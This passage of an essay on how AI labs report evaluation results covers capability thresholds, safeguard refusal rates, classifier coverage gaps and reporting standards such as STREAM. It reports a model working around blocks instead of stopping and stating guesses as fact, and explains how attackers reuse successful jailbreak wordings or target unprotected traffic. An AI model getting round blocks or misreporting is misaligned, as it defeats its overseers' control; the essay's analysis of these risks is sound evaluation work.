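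Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 by similar means. The model scored 161.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reads this as steady progress after an earlier jump. But the 95% intervals (157.3 to 165.4 and 156.2 to 162.8) overlap heavily, so one new model is weak evidence about whether the trend is getting steeper.

To document the model's weaknesses, Anthropic searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. The most common error in its examples was stating an unverified guess as fact, which happened in 41 uses (4.6%). In 9 (1.0%), the model worked around a block instead of stopping. These are real faults, but Anthropic gives no matching rate for its human researchers, who presumably also make unverified claims, so the 4.6% doesn't show how far the model falls short of them.

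METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied partly on the trend and on information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Moving away from strict thresholds makes sense because a threshold is of little use if no test can show whether a model has crossed it. But an overall judgement is harder to check because outsiders can't recompute it from a table of scores, so independent review matters more. For example, Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that the trust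 with authority to request an external review of the August report did not do so.

### Treating a threshold as reached

When a developer can't rule out a capability, it can act as if the model has it. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5 could give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it treats the model as having that capability and applies the corresponding protections. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but still prepared the report on sabotage risks that crossing it would have required.

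OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

Treating a threshold as reached avoids an argument about an ambiguous score, and wrongly assuming that a model is dangerous usually does less harm than wrongly assuming that it is safe. The choice is harder when the developer doesn't already have the safeguards that the threshold requires.

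Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop novel biological weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence to the contrary came from a defensive exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease. All six teams used the model, and two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three specialist teams. With so few teams, this would happen 20% of the time even if the two groups were equally good. Anthropic kept its conclusion but added classifiers to the public version, Claude Fable 5, to restrict advanced biological research.

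### Safeguards that score near 100%

A safeguard should score near the ceiling, but a score that high can also come from a test that is too easy. Anthropic introduced harder safeguard tests with Opus 4.6 because models were close to saturating the older ones. On the standard tests, 99.2% of Opus 4.6's responses and 97.84% of Mythos Preview's were harmless. At those rates, a million similar prompts would still produce about 8,000 and 21,600 harmful responses, respectively.

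A model with a perfect score on a safety test can still fail many times in use. If it refuses all of 1,000 independent harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3% by the zero-failure limit, or about 3,000 failures in a million similar requests.

The word "similar" matters because the test's denominator contains only harmful requests, while most people use a model for harmless things. Suppose one real request in 10,000 is harmful and the failure rate is 0.3%.

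| Requests | Harmful ones | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| A million harmful requests like those in the test | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| A million real requests, with harmful ones worded as in the test | 100 | 0.3 |
| A million real requests, with harmful ones all using a wording known to work | 100 | 100 |

The middle row makes the safeguard look better than the test showed, and the last row makes it look useless. If 3 of every 1,000 wordings always work, a test that samples wordings at random will measure a failure rate of 0.3%, but hostile users don't pick their wording at random. An attacker who finds a wording that works can keep using it and share it with others.

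An attacker may not need long to find a way past a model's safeguards. If each independent try has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 tries has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's bug bounty programme rewards people for finding ways past its safeguards. Unlike a refusal rate on a fixed list of requests, an organised search like this can show how much effort a determined attacker needs.

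A classifier can also make the opposite error and block harmless requests. As with the flagged transcripts, false alarms can far outnumber harmful requests even when the false alarm rate is low, because only 100 in a million requests here are harmful. Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage over precision in Fable 5's classifiers so that it could launch the model sooner, and said it would improve their precision afterwards.

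A safeguard's test score also applies only where the safeguard is running. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms the company uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these exchanges presumably had nothing to do with weapons, but the classifiers could not have stopped any that did.

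Small gaps in coverage can matter more than a classifier's errors. If a classifier misses 0.1% of the dangerous requests it checks but runs on only 99% of traffic, about 1.1% of dangerous requests will get past it, eleven times the rate in the test. This assumes dangerous requests are spread evenly across traffic. If attackers discover which 1% is unprotected, they can send all their requests there.

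## How to report a rate so that others can use it

Outsiders can check a developer's judgement about a dangerous capability or a safeguard only if they have the numbers behind it. Several groups have recently proposed rules for what an evaluation report should contain. They agree that reports should state uncertainty, but give much less guidance on which cases belong in the denominator and what the highest achievable score is.

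### What the proposed standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard, with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers must state how many questions they used and, if they ran only part of a longer test, how they chose that part. They must also report an interval with its confidence level, the number of runs, and the scores that would rule the capability in or out.

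Under STREAM, a report should also explain how the evaluators handled ambiguous questions and how much refusals affected the results. But no criterion explicitly requires the report to state whether a refusal counts as a failure, or how many runs crashed. In one of STREAM's sample passages, graders drop a question when they can't agree on a score, which removes 7% of responses. By the rule for missing cases, those responses could put the score anywhere in a seven-point range. The sample includes the 7% figure, but the criterion it illustrates doesn't require it.

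Two newer documents come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government's ISED, covers disclosure more broadly.

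| | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Questions used, and questions in the full test | Enough questions for adequate statistical power | A detailed description of the dataset |
| Attempts | Number of runs | Attempts per question, and the rule for combining them | Whether the result represents one try or many |
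| Exclusions | Ambiguous questions and the effect of refusals | A search for refusals in the logs, but no counting rule | No explicit rule |
| Uncertainty | Interval or standard error, and number of runs | Interval or standard error | Interval for almost all evaluations |
| Ceiling | Quality checks on the answer key | A check for saturation when choosing a test | How closely the models' scores cluster |

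None of the three explicitly requires an estimate of the highest score a test allows. The network's guide does not cover the interpretation of results.

The guide also advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, typically 20% to 30% of the total, so that they don't tailor the prompts to the questions that count. This can shrink the denominator. On a 100-question test, it leaves only 20 to 30 scored questions, each worth 3.3 to 5 percentage points. The network calls the split a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test can reserve a smaller share for adjustments.

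ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval. It warns that a second model with 87 correct answers may not be better. Results for each question would allow a more direct comparison, but they couldn't establish that the second model is better. Even if it answered the same 83 questions correctly and four more, two equally good models that differed on four questions would split them that unevenly 12.5% of the time. By this test, a lead of fewer than six questions is never significant at the usual 5% level, however long the benchmark.

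The network's guide builds on a US draft that, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), recommends that evaluators consider reporting both totals and results for individual questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft in January 2026.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects existing records and flags what is missing, rather than asking developers to fill in another form. It traces a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to a particular version of the test, a subset of its questions and a scoring rule, which helps a reader find the right denominator. But its reproducibility check draws mainly on settings such as the prompt template, so a result could pass without any account of excluded cases.

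### What evaluators report in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only about 71 of them (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The exact share is somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who independently assessed 46 of the papers agreed only moderately on average across all the questions (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But checking whether a paper has error bars is easier than judging whether it defines "reasoning" well, and no plausible amount of disagreement would raise the 16% to a majority.

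An interval for performance on similar questions is valid only if the benchmark's questions are a fair sample of them. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even some of their tasks, so adding intervals to the other papers would not be enough on its own.

Developers' safety reports are also patchy. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of 23 criteria, 16 (70%) were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports.

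That 70% resembles a pass@k rate, because a criterion counted if it was met anywhere. The best single evaluation met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. On one virology test, Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. No report stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

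All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the audit can't show whether the standard has changed anything. Reed and colleagues also chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, which suggests that typical reports were worse.

In the largest audit, which is more recent, Reuel and colleagues applied their software to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. This measure is strict because one blank field is enough for a combination to count, and developers may have published some of the missing settings that nobody entered in the database.

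Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That 51.9% is a conditional rate whose denominator covers only the small minority of results with more than one source.

### One headline, rewritten

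Suppose the spreadsheet company announces that a new version of its model "succeeded 95% of the time". A full report might read:

> The model repaired the spreadsheet in 456 of 480 attempts (95.0%), with five attempts at each of 96 tasks. The 95% interval for similar tasks is 89.9% to 97.6%. The model solved 86 tasks every time, 7 sometimes and 3 never. Before the test, the evaluators removed 4 of the original 100 tasks because the known correct repair failed the automatic check. They counted five refusals, all on one payroll task, as failures. They reran six attempts that a power cut had interrupted. The previous version succeeded in 432 attempts (90.0%) on the same tasks under the same rules. The difference is 5.0 points, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 7.6. A later review found two tasks whose checks reject every correct repair. Neither version passed them, so the highest possible score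 was 470 of 480 (97.9%).

Each addition lets a reader work out something that the headline hides:

| Addition | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|
| Results by task | The model solved 89.6% of tasks every time and 96.9% at least once |
| Four tasks removed | Over all 100 tasks, the rate would be between 91.2% and 95.2% |
| Five refusals | Without them, the rate is 456 of 475, or 96.0% |
| Six attempts rerun | If the interrupted attempts had counted as failures, the rate would be at least 93.8% |
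| The previous version's result | Failures fell by half, from 48 to 24 |
| The real ceiling | A better model could gain at most 2.9 points, not 5 |

The model repeated each task, so the interval is calculated as if the 480 attempts were about 134 independent ones. Counting all 480 as independent would give an interval of 92.7% to 96.6%.

The ceiling also changes the comparison between the two versions. Ten of each version's failures were on the two faulty tasks, which no model could pass. On the other 94 tasks, failures fell from 38 to 14, a reduction of 63%, compared with 50% across all tasks.

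The comparison works only because both versions were tested on the same tasks under the same rules, which isn't true of every comparison in STREAM's own sample text. One of its tables compares a model's average score over five runs, 47.3%, with a best-of-five score of 63.7% from a setup that also had better software and a larger budget. The table labels these changes, but a reader can't tell how much of the 16.4-point gain came from taking the best of five.

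### Remedies for a saturated test

The new spreadsheet model is 2.9 points from the ceiling, so the company will soon need another way to measure progress. The most direct remedy is to use harder tasks, and changing the answer format can sometimes make tasks harder. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format had reached their ceiling. That is plausible, though OpenAI had also used an earlier set of questions.

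New tasks take expert time to write and may have faults of their own, as those in SWE-bench Pro did. They also make new scores harder to compare with earlier ones. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both the old and new versions of a revised benchmark, which at least shows how the two relate.

Reporting failures instead of successes takes almost no effort. It makes a change from 95% to 97.5% easier to notice, because the failure rate halves from 5% to 2.5%, but it adds no information and makes faulty tasks more prominent. In the invented report, 10 of the 24 failures came from the two faulty checks. Reading the failures is more useful, especially if evaluators also grade their severity, as researchers at Princeton University recommend, because an ordinary score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each.

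Requiring success on every attempt lowers the spreadsheet model's score from 95.0% to 89.6%, which leaves more room for improvement. The Princeton researchers make a strong case for repeated runs, because a model that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. In their study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while a combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary and used a limited set of benchmarks.

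Requiring a model to succeed on all five attempts at a task leaves more room for scores to improve, but takes about five times as much compute as a single attempt. That room shrinks as models get better. A model that succeeds on 99% of independent attempts will succeed five times in a row about 95% of the time. Repeated attempts also don't fix faulty tasks.

When two models solve every task, the time or cost per success can still distinguish them. If both repair all 96 spreadsheets, but one costs $2 per repair and the other 20 cents, many customers will care about that difference. Cost per success has limits as a measure, though, because prices change and some attackers can afford high costs.

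Retiring a test that is too easy for the best models saves money and stops people from reading meaning into tiny gaps between scores. But it also means that new models can no longer be compared with old ones on that test, which may still be useful for choosing among small, cheap models. Akhtar and colleagues recommend criteria for deciding when to revise or retire a benchmark.

A saturated test can still catch tasks that a model stops being able to do, which is why Anthropic recommends keeping some. Suppose a model normally fails about one of 200 tasks, and an update breaks four others. Five failures would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time, so the developer would notice. If the model normally solved only half of the tasks, its score would vary by about seven tasks from run to run, and the developer could easily miss the four broken ones. Developers should run a saturated test after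 every update but stop using it to rank the best models.

Harder tasks are best for measuring how much more capable models have become, but repeated attempts are better for deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised, even when harder tasks are available.

### Objections to full reporting

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A test about weapons may contain dangerous information, and a published description of a successful attack could help others repeat it. Publishing questions also risks contamination, because later models may train on them. ISED therefore suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer of the model.

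But these are mainly reasons to withhold questions, answers and methods. Nobody can learn how to make a weapon from the fact that a model refused 12 of 80 questions. If a detail is sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to leave it out as long as an independent party has seen it and vouches for it in the report. This is a reasonable compromise, though readers must trust that party because they can't redo the calculation.

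Cost is a stronger objection. McCaslin and colleagues say that developers can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template. Counts and exclusions are easy to report because they are already in the logs, but repeated runs and reviews of faulty tasks take money and expert time. A small evaluator could reasonably skip both, provided it reports that it made one attempt per task and didn't check the ceiling.

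Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators have not widely adopted forms and checklists, partly because filling them in duplicates work. Automatic collection would reduce that burden, but it can't recover counts that nobody recorded.

Full reports are also harder to read. The invented one is about 150 words, which is too long for a headline. A short version could be "95% of attempts (456 of 480, on 96 tasks), up from 90%", with the rest in a note.

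McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet their standard, STREAM, even if the evaluation was badly flawed, because STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. ISED adds that overly rigid rules could encourage developers to game them. Neither problem justifies leaving out the counts, because readers are less likely to find the flaws without them.
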